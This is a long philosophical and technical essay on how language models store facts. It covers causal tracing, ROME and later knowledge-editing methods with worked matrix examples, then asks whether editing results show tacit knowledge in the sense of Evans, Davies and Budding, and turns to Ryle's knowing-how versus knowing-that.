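Their search method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model works normally and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less probable. The third run has the same noise, but at one token and one layer the researchers put back the activation they saved from the normal run. The effect of that activation is

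effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Meng and colleagues did this for every token and layer in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and averaged the results over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of MLP layers brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention layers brought back only 1.6. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

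The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

Tracing, however, changes only activations. It shows where information about Seattle is present as the model runs, but the weights that supply that information may be elsewhere. To test the claim about weights, the researchers had to change some of those weights.

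### Rank-one model editing

Their editing method is rank-one model editing, or ROME. It uses the per-layer reading of keys and values, and treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory like the one that stored the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. An edit has four steps:

1. Choose a layer in the middle of the model, with tracing as a guide, and the last token of the subject's name.
2. Compute the subject's key, k\*. The researchers put the name after 50 short random pieces of text and average the hidden activations at its last token.
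3. Find a new value, v\*. They search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model does not lose track of what sort of thing the Space Needle is.
4. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\*.

The formula for the last step is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

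Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the output the researchers want and the output W gives now. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that W′k\* equals v\*. The matrix C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of other inputs, so it records the directions in which those keys tend to point. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ turns the change away from those directions. The researchers estimate C once, from a sample of Wikipedia text.

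The matrix they add has rank one, which means it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It has the same form as the product vkᵀ that stores one fact in a simple memory.

### An edit worked by hand

The layer with two landmarks is small enough to show what C does. Its weights W have the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The Eiffel Tower's key is k₁ = (1, 0) and the Colosseum's is k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose we want to edit the layer to place the Colosseum in Athens, whose value is (−1, 0). The Colosseum's key currently gives (0.6, 1), so the output has to change by (−1.6, −1).

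If we ignore C, we multiply this difference by the Colosseum's key and add the product to W. The new rows are (0.04, −1.28) and (0, 0). The Colosseum's key now gives (−1, 0), as we wanted, but the Eiffel Tower's output falls from (1, 0.6) to (0.04, 0). Paris still scores higher than Rome, but by 0.04 instead of 0.4, so a little noise could now change the answer.

If we compute C from both keys, its rows are (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and

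C⁻¹k₂ = (0, 1.25)

This vector is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's key, so a change along it cannot affect the output for that key. The edited matrix W′ has the rows (1, −2) and (0.6, −0.45). It maps the Colosseum's key to (−1, 0) and still maps the Eiffel Tower's key to exactly (1, 0.6).

The protection is complete only because there are no more facts than dimensions. Suppose the layer also stores a third landmark, with the key (0, 1). To keep the outputs for both unedited landmarks the same, the change would have to be at right angles to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. C then gives a compromise, the edit with the smallest total squared change to the stored outputs. With these three keys, it happens to be the same edit we get by ignoring C, and the Eiffel Tower's output again falls to (0.04, 0).

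A real layer's keys have thousands of dimensions, but a large model has information about far more subjects than that, so an edit will usually disturb something. ROME uses C to preserve other facts, though only approximately, so *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) goes too far in saying that ROME has no explicit mechanism for this.

### The results from 2022

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that they compiled. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one for nearly all of the original prompts and 96.4% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, with a limit on how much each weight could change, worked nearly as well on the original prompts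 but on only 48.7% of the rephrased ones.

In one example, researchers edited a model's weights to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, a sentence it had not been given. The edit did not change the field the model gave for Robert Millikan, another physicist.

Part of this success follows from algebra alone. The formula makes W′k\* equal v\* for any matrix W, even one filled with random numbers, so being able to write a new value into a layer is no evidence of what the layer stored before. The informative results are that one value changed the model's answers to many differently worded prompts, and that the keys for other subjects were different enough that the edit had little effect on them.

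The tests were also fairly easy, because the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, even if the model would actually say something else. The edits also worked in only one direction. A model edited with a sentence that places a landmark in Seattle needs a second edit before it can name that landmark when asked about Seattle, as one would expect given that models recall ordinary facts in one direction too.

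### Editing where the fact is not

Using tracing to choose a layer makes sense if an edit works best where the old fact is. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that assumption with 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that researchers normally edit. Hase and colleagues applied ROME at nine layers and compared its success at each with the size of the tracing effect there.

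The tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where people usually edit GPT-J, edits did slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was equally unhelpful at predicting how well edits carried over to paraphrases or spared similar subjects. The researchers also tried erasing a fact instead of replacing it, which ought to depend more on where the fact is. Across all versions of the experiment, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in results.

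Tracing itself may be part of the problem. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts. They got layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. These are single examples, but they suggest that a fact doesn't have one layer that tracing could find.

Hase and colleagues offer a different explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The outputs of a transformer's layers add up, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can outweigh the rest. Suppose five layers each add 1 point to the score for Paris. If someone edits one of them to add 10 points for Rome instead, the model answers "Rome", though the other four still add 4 points for Paris. It wouldn't matter much which layer they edited, and it could even be a sixth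 layer that had contributed nothing about the tower before.

The researchers admit a problem with this hypothesis. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the layers can't be fully interchangeable. Still, their results undermine an inference that many papers had relied on. If an edit can work in a layer that apparently didn't contain the old fact, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was in the edited layer.

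### What should follow from a new fact

Someone who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will also conclude that it is in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits to find out whether edited models do likewise. One of its edits gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The questions then check six things:

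- whether facts that follow logically have changed, such as Prince now being Carminowe's sibling
- whether the model can go on from the new fact, for example to the professions of Prince's siblings
- whether it can arrive at the new fact from elsewhere, for example from "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records"
- whether the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson"
- whether Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, is still a sibling
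- whether unrelated facts about Prince, such as who his mother is, have stayed the same

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions about facts the model could recall beforehand. Even so, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. The methods did well when a question used another name for the subject. On GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each of the two kinds of question that combined facts.

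It also scored only 37.6% on unrelated questions about the same subject, which the unedited model had answered correctly. CounterFact had not revealed this damage because it tested similar subjects, not other facts about the same one. The design of ROME makes such damage likely. In a model that processes text from left to right, the key at the end of "Prince" cannot depend on whether the rest of the sentence is about a sibling or a mother. Replacing the value for that key therefore replaces everything the layer contributes about Prince. The search for v\* is designed to preserve what sort of thing the subject is, but it doesn't check each of the other facts.

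*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models on questions that combine several facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. After it was edited with ROME, GPT-J gave the new answer for 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the combined questions correctly, down from 40.5% before editing.

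The researchers had kept only questions for which GPT-J could recall every separate fact, yet the unedited model answered only 40.5% of them correctly. Failing to draw a conclusion is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks one of the premises. The model may also have answered some questions without combining facts. Newspapers often mention a prime minister's spouse, so it could have learned that answer directly, and it would then give the old answer after the edit. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, which makes such shortcuts less useful, it answered 39.5% of the questions correctly before editing and 19.9% after, a smaller gap but still a large one.

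How an edit works also explains some of the failures. ROME's change takes effect when the model computes something close to k\*. If the edited fact is the second step of a question, its subject may not appear in the prompt, and the model may not produce a similar key partway through its layers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests edits to the first and second steps separately and tries redundant edits in different layers. Logical consequences also remain a problem, and *ChainEdit* (2025) calls them the most challenging category of ripple effect.

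Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On average, it beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. This result fits Cummins's distinction between premises and executed rules. A fact in the prompt produces activations that the model can use together with other information, while a ROME edit makes the model respond differently when a certain key appears.

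### Ordinary questions and many edits

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing could correct a model's actual mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from standard question-answering tests, a set they call QAEdit, and edited the right answers into the model for those it got wrong. Earlier papers had reported success rates of around 96%, but on Llama-2-7b-chat six methods averaged 38.5%, and ROME scored 58.5%.

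Most of the drop came from stricter marking. Earlier tests had usually given the model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer, and had cut off its reply at the length of the correct answer. In a controlled comparison using ROME on Llama-3-8b, 95.4% of replies were right when the researchers cut them off like this, but only 47.8% were right when they let the model finish. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

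That is a failure for someone who wants to correct a chatbot. It is less clearly evidence against the claim that the new fact is in the weights, since the model did produce the answer before it went wrong. But it does suggest that the edit pushed the model toward certain words without connecting to whatever normally lets it detect that it has answered the question.

A larger problem appears when edits accumulate. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate on QAEdit was 0.1% in each of three models, and the models lost nearly all their correct answers to unrelated questions. Crosstalk is a simple explanation for at least some of this, because each edit slightly disturbs what is already in the layer, including earlier edits.

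Later methods try to control the disturbance. MEMIT, from the same group as ROME, spreads an edit over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. As Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, write it, the usual aim is to find a change Δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ contain those of the knowledge to preserve. The first term measures how far the edits fall short of the new values, and the second measures how much they disturb the preserved knowledge. AlphaEdit (2025) adds a stricter rule by projecting each change onto directions at right angles to the protected keys. In the two-landmark layer, with only the Eiffel Tower to protect, the one permitted direction is (0, 1), and an exact edit along it gives the same W′ as before. Once the protected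 keys span the whole space, no such direction remains, and the method has to allow some overlap.

Wang and colleagues found that the damage still builds up over a long series of edits. Their method gives more weight to the second term whenever the accumulated damage passes a limit. After 10,000 edits, its average success rate was 94.41%, compared with 82.52% for the best alternative. It also kept the models' general abilities stable, while every alternative destroyed them. These rates come from the older kind of test, so they can't be compared with the QAEdit results.

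The measured success of an edit still depends heavily on how it is tested. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit. The success rate was 96.2% when the researchers gave the model the correct beginning of each answer, 78% when it had to write the whole answer itself, and 67.8% when they also rephrased the question.

They then gave edited models a choice between the old answer and the new one, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. Models often chose the old answer even though they wrote the new one in response to an open-ended question. The researchers call this "surface compliance". One model wrote "DC Universe", as its editors intended, but chose the old answer, "New Gods", when both were listed. Another editing method made the new answers, on average, thousands of times as probable as the old ones on the edited prompts,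 but models edited this way still didn't reliably choose the new answers.

This may be partly because a multiple-choice question, unlike an open one, contains the old answer. If a model links New Gods to the subject in both directions, editing the link from the subject to New Gods leaves the reverse link in place, and reading "New Gods" in the list of options could activate it.

*ALOE* (2026) separates two problems in editing. The write problem is what to put into the model, and the address problem is which internal states should receive it. If the address is too narrow, the model memorizes one prompt and fails on rewordings. If it is too broad, the edit changes answers it should leave alone. Most failures so far look like address problems.

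Some of the best evidence for this comes from masked diffusion models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that edits to these models work when the new answer is a single token but fail more often as it gets longer. Guo and colleagues hid different parts of the statement they wanted to teach, fitted a single value to the resulting range of keys, and added a separate entry for the reverse direction. Correct answers to reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. In published results for left-to-right models, editing methods had gained less than three percentage points on such questions.

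### Replacing a fact or overriding it

Within a single layer, there is no difference between changing the stored fact and adding a new response that outweighs the old one. The matrix W′, with rows (1, −2) and (0.6, −0.45), is exactly what we would get if we designed a layer from scratch to output (1, 0.6) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. When the input is the Colosseum's key, no part of W′ pushes the output toward Rome.

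A difference appears only if the old fact has support elsewhere, such as in other layers, under other keys or in the reverse direction. Most of the evidence suggests that it has. Edits work in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, and old answers come back in multiple-choice tests. Facts that researchers said they had removed have also sometimes been recoverable. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with edits that suppress some paraphrases and miss others.

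Benz and colleagues looked at how an edited answer develops inside GPT-2 XL. When the unedited model completes "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa among its ten most likely words appears at layer 39. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. They argue that a real update to the stored fact should have emerged at about the same depth as the original. This is one fact in one old model, but the early appearance is what we would expect from a method that searches for whatever vector most effectively produces the word "Germany", without requiring the vector to resemble the model's usual way of representing a birthplace.

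*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of ROME's change to the weights can help identify which layer it edited. This is evidence that the model acquired the new association in an unusual way, but not that it uses the association unusually.

ROME is therefore better described as overriding a fact than as replacing it, at least when the model has learned the fact from many texts. But the difference seems to be one of degree. Each edit blocks some of the ways the model can reach the old answer, and an edit that covers more wordings and both directions blocks more of them. If an edit blocked them all, including those that go through other facts, there would seem to be no reason to call it overriding rather than replacing.

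### Does editing reveal separate beliefs?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded in 1990 that their case against separate beliefs would be in serious trouble if networks turned out to contain a hidden but discrete code. For edited facts, selective editing comes close to finding one. They had called it senseless to ask which features encode an added proposition, but after a ROME edit the question has an answer. The matrix Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ encodes the proposition, given the keys that the rest of the model supplies. It shares every weight it changes with other facts, but an engineer who kept a copy of the matrix could subtract it and get the original model back.

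So weights that serve many facts at once can also hold a separate item. This doesn't show whether trained facts are stored that way, because the formula would add an association just as well to a layer that had never stored any. To show that training had left a discrete encoding of the Eiffel Tower's location, researchers would have to remove part of the weights and find that the model lost only that fact, however they asked about it. Neither the edits nor the removals so far meet that standard.

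In the ordinary view that the 1990 paper describes, beliefs can be gained or lost one at a time, and they also combine to produce further beliefs. The failed consequences show that edited associations combine badly, so most of them are not much like beliefs, even if they are discrete.

However, a model that puts the tower in Rome and still puts it in France has facts that are, if anything, too separate. These failures therefore don't support the opposite view, that a network's facts are too entangled to separate. If the facts were that entangled, changing the tower's city should also change its country. People's beliefs are not this separate, as Egan's example of Henry and the unplugged phone showed.

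The damage to other facts about the same subject is better evidence for entanglement. Editing a model to give Prince a new sibling may also change its answer about his mother, which suggests that the unit ROME can edit is usually larger than a single proposition. It is closer to everything that one layer adds when the model processes a name.

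## Is there a middle ground between a stated rule and mere conformity to it?

A model's answers about where the Eiffel Tower is might all have one internal cause, or the model might have learned to answer each wording of the question separately. On the philosopher Martin Davies's account, only a model with a single cause behind its answers has tacit knowledge of the tower's location. His account grew out of a dispute about grammar, over whether people can follow rules they can't state.

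### Quine's challenge to Chomsky

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two systems of rules for English grammar, an old-fashioned one modeled on Latin and a streamlined modern one, that count the same sentences as grammatical. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the first system and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. For Quine, behavior fits a rule if it conforms to the rule, as a falling stone conforms to the law of falling bodies, but a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Both systems therefore fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding them.

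Noam Chomsky and his followers believed in a middle ground between fitting a rule and being guided by it. They held that native speakers have one particular set of rules in mind, even though they can't state it. Quine asks what would make this true of one set and false of another that allows the same sentences. If only one set were reasonably simple, linguists could choose it for that reason alone, and the claim about speakers' minds would add nothing.

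For example, one grammar might divide "Dogs chase cats" into "dogs" and "chase cats", and another into "dogs chase" and "cats". Quine thinks that asking native speakers which division is right would be circular, because we don't yet know what the question means. He doesn't rule out the middle ground, but he demands that any claim about it "link up somehow" with speakers' dispositions to behave in observable ways that go beyond judging which sentences are grammatical.

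Neural networks raise the same problem. Budding describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It may conform equally well to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. We could test which rule fits better by showing it a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils. But the result would only help us describe what the network does, and we still wouldn't know what inside the network makes it do that.

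### One disposition for each rule

Gareth Evans answered a challenge of this kind in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). He considered a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred sentences such as "Anna sings". One theory of the language has a hundred axioms, each stating the meaning of one sentence. Another derives the same meanings from twenty-one axioms, one for each word and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Because both theories give every sentence the same meaning, a speaker's understanding of the sentences fits both.

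According to Evans, a speaker who tacitly knows the second theory has twenty dispositions, one for each word, each with its own causal basis. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes them as dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. On this view, the right theory is the one whose structure matches the causal structure of the physical states, presumably brain states, that underlie those dispositions.

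This gives Quine some observable differences to look for. A speaker with a separate disposition for each word can understand "Anna runs" the first time they hear it, if they have learned "Anna" and "runs" from other sentences. If an injury destroys their grasp of "Anna", they should lose all ten sentences about Anna at once. A speaker who learned the hundred sentences one by one would have to learn "Anna runs" separately, and could lose it while still understanding the other nine sentences about Anna.

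Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief. A rat that avoids a food that once made it sick has a disposition with only one use. A person who believes the food is poisonous can also warn a friend about it or serve it to an enemy. Tacit knowledge of what "Anna" means is more like the rat's disposition, since the speaker can use it only to understand sentences.

### Davies's three conditions

Davies developed Evans's idea, and in "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks" (1990) he applied it to neural networks. He set three conditions.

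The first condition is semantic description, which requires the system's inputs and outputs to mean something. A rock rolling down a hill does not meet it, but a language model easily does, since its inputs and outputs are words.

The main condition is causal systematicity. Suppose that several transitions from input to output share a pattern, as when prompts about the location of the Eiffel Tower all lead to "Paris". For Davies, the system is causally systematic relative to that pattern if it contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of those transitions. If each transition has a separate explanation, the system merely conforms to the pattern.

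The third condition, syntactic structure, concerns how the right inputs reach the common cause. Davies uses "syntactic" to mean a physical property of an input that determines what the input causes, not grammatical structure. A mechanism that responds to all prompts about the Eiffel Tower can't directly detect that they are about the tower. The prompts must share some physical property that triggers it, such as the activity of a particular unit.

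Budding illustrates causal systematicity with a toy network that classifies landmarks as being in Paris or Berlin. Two versions of this network could give identical answers to every prompt they receive. The first has one hidden unit that responds to all prompts about the Eiffel Tower and another for all prompts about the Brandenburg Gate. The second has memorized its training data and has a separate hidden unit for each prompt.

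We can tell the two networks apart by taking one hidden unit that leads to "Paris" and reconnecting it so that it leads to "Berlin". In the first network, this changes the answer to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, including "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". In the second, it changes the answer to only one prompt. Answers to prompts about the Brandenburg Gate stay the same in both networks.

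The same experiment would identify a third design, in which one hidden unit responds to all landmarks in Paris. If we reconnected that unit, the model's answers would also place the Sacré-Cœur in Berlin. This network has a common cause for answers about Paris landmarks, but none specific to the Eiffel Tower. So asking whether a network is causally systematic makes sense only if we specify the pattern.

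Budding presents such interventions as an answer to Quine, and they are a good one. Although the networks ordinarily give the same answers, they differ in how they are disposed to answer after someone changes a connection, and anyone can observe that difference. Evans had to wait for speakers to learn or lose a word, but engineers can alter any weight.

### Coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the third condition. His reason comes from an example of Smolensky's. The example begins with Zenon Pylyshyn's suggestion for finding a network's representation of coffee, which was to take its representation of a cup with coffee and subtract its representation of a cup without coffee.

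Smolensky imagines that the network has units for features such as a hot liquid, a burnt odor, an upright container with a handle, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. The subtraction removes the container but leaves the hot liquid, the burnt odor, and the brown liquid touching porcelain, so the result represents coffee in a cup rather than coffee in general. Starting with a can of coffee, or a tree with coffee growing on it, gives quite different patterns. Coffee on a tree, for example, is neither hot nor liquid.

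Davies reasoned that if no part of the pattern is the same in every context, the inputs about coffee share no property that could engage a single mechanism. Different mechanisms may then process them, and we would have no grounds for crediting the network with any tacit knowledge about coffee.

Schröder, in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that this criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. This is odd, because a network, unlike a table, can often handle new inputs. Schröder proposes a different version of causal systematicity, which he connects with the idea that one physical basis can ground many dispositions. A simple example is the matrix that stored the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, whose weights ground both dispositions even though we can subtract either fact and leave the other.

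Davies also hoped to show that causally systematic thinking requires a language of thought, in which the mind works with inner symbols much like words. Schröder thinks that Davies asks too little of a syntactic property for this purpose too, because a property that merely determines what an input causes need not belong to anything like a word. If Schröder is right, a network might satisfy Davies's third condition without containing symbols.

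### Is nearness enough?

Budding accepts the first two conditions and relaxes the third. In a language model, inputs with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Budding argues that this closeness can substitute for a shared property, because it lets the network recognize similar inputs and process them in the same way. Smolensky had already made a similar point about the patterns for coffee, which have a family resemblance. He says their approximate equivalence serves almost the same function as the exact equivalence of repeated symbols.

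A small example suggests that Davies's condition may not need relaxing. Suppose the Eiffel Tower has the vector (1, 0) in one context and (0.96, 0.28) in another, while the Colosseum has (0.6, 0.8). A hidden unit has incoming weights (1, 0) and a bias of −0.8, and is active only when its total is above zero. The tower's vectors give totals of 0.2 and 0.16, and the Colosseum's gives −0.2, so the unit is active for the tower in both contexts but not for the Colosseum. The tower's two vectors differ, but they share the exact physical property of putting this unit above its threshold.

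However, we can also build a network that memorizes the same vectors. It gives each of the tower's two vectors its own hidden unit, with incoming weights equal to that vector and a bias of −0.98. Each unit's total is then 0.02 for its own vector and −0.02 for the other, so neither unit responds to both. The vectors are as close as before. Their closeness makes a common cause possible, but whether there is one depends on how the network's weights divide the space. Budding admits that it is difficult to confirm that similar inputs go through identical processing.

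Crediting a model with tacit knowledge of one fact requires a common cause for that fact in particular. Nearness between vectors alone doesn't provide it, because nearness can group inputs that involve different facts. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the Eiffel Tower's vector may be close to the Sacré-Cœur's. A question about the tower's height may also be close to a question about its location.

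Davies's objection is weaker for some prompts because of how transformers process text. Budding credits the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, but in a standard transformer this layer gives the token "Tower" the same vector in every sentence, though some models add information about its position. Later layers add the context. So all prompts that name the tower in the usual way do share an exact property at the input, the tokens of its name.

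In a model that reads from left to right, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" produce identical activations at "Tower" in every layer, because the words up to that point are the same. "Cup with coffee" is a harder case because "cup with" comes before "coffee" and can change its vector. How close the vectors are matters in cases like this, and when a prompt describes the tower without naming it.

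### Did the common cause exist before the edit?

Budding argues that language models are causally systematic, relying on experiments in which Meng and colleagues edited facts with ROME. If an MLP layer's key-value pair is the common cause of a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower, changing it should change all of those answers and no others. Most edits also changed the model's answers to paraphrased prompts and left its answers about other subjects unchanged. Budding takes this as "compelling preliminary evidence" that some models have tacit knowledge.

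But an edit can carry over to paraphrases even if the model's answers had no common cause beforehand. Suppose a model learned three wordings of the question separately, with a different route from each wording to "Paris", and each route adds 1 point to the score for Paris. At an early layer, all three wordings still produce nearly the same vector at the word "Tower". An engineer edits that layer so that this vector adds 10 points to the score for Rome. The model then answers "Rome" to all three wordings, so the edit has generalized perfectly, but the edit itself created the common cause of these answers.

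The three wordings must have had something in common before the edit, because a single change to the weights affected them all. This is evidence for Davies's third condition, in Budding's relaxed form. It is much weaker evidence for causal systematicity, which concerns how the model arrived at "Paris" before the edit.

Hase and colleagues found that edits work about equally well in different places. Budding cites this finding and concludes that tracing may not reliably locate common causes. The finding also means that an edit can succeed without changing the original cause.

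Budding also questions whether researchers can interpret these interventions causally at all, and suggests using criteria such as those of the philosopher James Woodward. On Woodward's account, an ideal intervention on a suspected cause affects the outcome only through that cause. ROME searches for any vector that makes the model produce the new answer, so the vector it finds could work through a path the model didn't use before.

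Weakening something the model already has is more informative, as Dai and colleagues did when they silenced "knowledge neurons". Those neurons mattered for most of a fact's prompts, so several wordings shared them as a cause. But they were at best part of the cause, and we don't know whether all the wordings shared the rest.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models, trained on biographies of imaginary people, offer a different kind of evidence because nobody edited them. The models that could recite a biography but not answer questions about it resemble Budding's memorizing network. In the models trained on biographies with varied wording, classifiers could read a person's details from the activations at the name, as we would expect if the variation had produced a common cause of the answers. But this shows only that the information is present at the name. To show that it causes the answers, someone would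 still have to alter it there and check that the answers to differently worded questions changed together.

### Tacit knowledge in degrees

A perfectly systematic network would pass every test for paraphrases and for unrelated facts, but real models don't. Budding suggests that some edits may miss the common cause, or that common causes in distributed networks may lack clear boundaries. Budding doesn't say whether a model with a partial common cause has tacit knowledge, lacks it, or has it to some degree.

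An average score doesn't show whether tacit knowledge of a fact comes in degrees. If edits carry over to 90% of paraphrases, every fact might have a common cause that covers nine wordings in ten, which would suggest that it does. But nine facts in ten might instead have a common cause that covers every wording, and the rest none, which would give no reason to think so.

Even then, we could often say that the model has full tacit knowledge of something narrower. A cause that works for prompts about the tower's location but has no effect on "Which famous landmarks are in Paris?" is a complete common cause of answers that go from the tower to its city. This fits Davies's account, which is about rules that lead from inputs to outputs. But we must be able to describe the narrower pattern in terms of meaning before running the test. Otherwise, we could always invent a pattern to fit whichever prompts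 an edit happened to change.

It seems harder to deny that tacit representation comes in degrees when a common cause contributes only part of each answer. Suppose five layers each add 1 point to the answer "Paris" on every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and 3 points are enough for the model to give that answer. Silencing any one layer changes no answers, so testing layers one at a time would reveal no common cause. Silencing three together changes all the answers. Budding accepts that common causes may be spread over several layers in this way. It seems reasonable to count the five layers as one cause, because they act together on the same prompts.

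But some layers may help with only some wordings. If a model relies partly on a shared cause and partly on memorized phrases, its answers don't come from a single source, however we describe them. It is then natural to say that the model has tacit knowledge to the extent that the shared cause produces its answers. Davies's contrast between a common cause and separate causes would then describe two ends of a scale, and language models would probably fall at different points on it for different facts. Budding discusses GPT-J, an early model, so newer models may fall elsewhere.

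### Common causes without content

Davies's account provides a middle ground. Two networks that give the same answers can differ in tacit knowledge because their dispositions can have different causal bases, so tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than conforming to it. Neither network needs to contain a statement of the rule.

Davies's account is less helpful to someone who wants to show that weights represent facts. Davies requires the inputs and outputs to have meanings, but he doesn't require the common cause between them to have one. Budding agrees that common causes "might, but need not" have semantic descriptions of their own. Ramsey could therefore accept everything in Davies's account except perhaps the word "knowledge", since a single structure can ground many dispositions without representing anything.

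A system can have a common cause for its behavior without having explicit representations, and the reverse is also possible. Consider two calculators, one with a circuit that handles carrying and one that looks up each sum in a table. A fault in the carrying circuit spoils every sum that involves carrying, while a fault in one table entry spoils only that sum. By Davies's standard, the first calculator has tacit knowledge of the rule for carrying because the circuit is a common cause of all those sums, even though the circuit may have no content. The second has no such common cause, so it lacks that knowledge. Yet by Dennett's definition, the second is the one with explicit representations, because it reads the entries in its table.

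The word "knowledge" is also open to dispute. Budding notes that knowing the capital of France ordinarily requires the concepts of France and of a capital, but states of tacit knowledge may involve no concepts. Budding sets this problem aside and uses the term only for a structure that explains behavior.

Budding thinks training probably gives a model's internal structure some relation to the meanings of the words it predicts, and hopes researchers will be able to describe common causes in terms of meaning. Finding a common cause would give them a definite part of the network to study, rather than only the claim that the knowledge is somewhere in the weights. They would still need other evidence to work out what the cause represents, if anything. A single cause that led from every mention of the Eiffel Tower's location to "Paris" would produce the same answers whether it represented where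 the tower is, how people write about the tower, or nothing.

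## Is a language model's factual knowledge knowing that or knowing how?

A single cause behind many right answers could be a skill, like the ability to swim. This suggests an argument that language models don't know facts. A model's weights give it abilities, and having an ability is knowing how to do something. On this argument, a model that answers "Paris" knows how to continue a text about the Eiffel Tower but does not know that the tower is in Paris.

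The distinction behind this argument comes from Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Ryle thought philosophers had concentrated on knowledge of facts and either ignored skills or tried to explain them as knowledge of more facts.

### The chess player who knows all the maxims

Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a poor player every rule and tactic he can think of. The poor player can recite them from memory but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which one fits the position or how to apply it. Telling him more truths would not be enough to make him a good player.

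Ryle argues that some intelligent actions don't depend on considering a proposition first. People can consider propositions intelligently or stupidly. The chess player, for example, might think hard about a maxim that has nothing to do with his position. If acting intelligently always required first considering a suitable proposition, he could choose the right maxim intelligently only by first considering another proposition, and so on without end. The same regress arises in Dennett's example of a machine that adds by consulting written rules.

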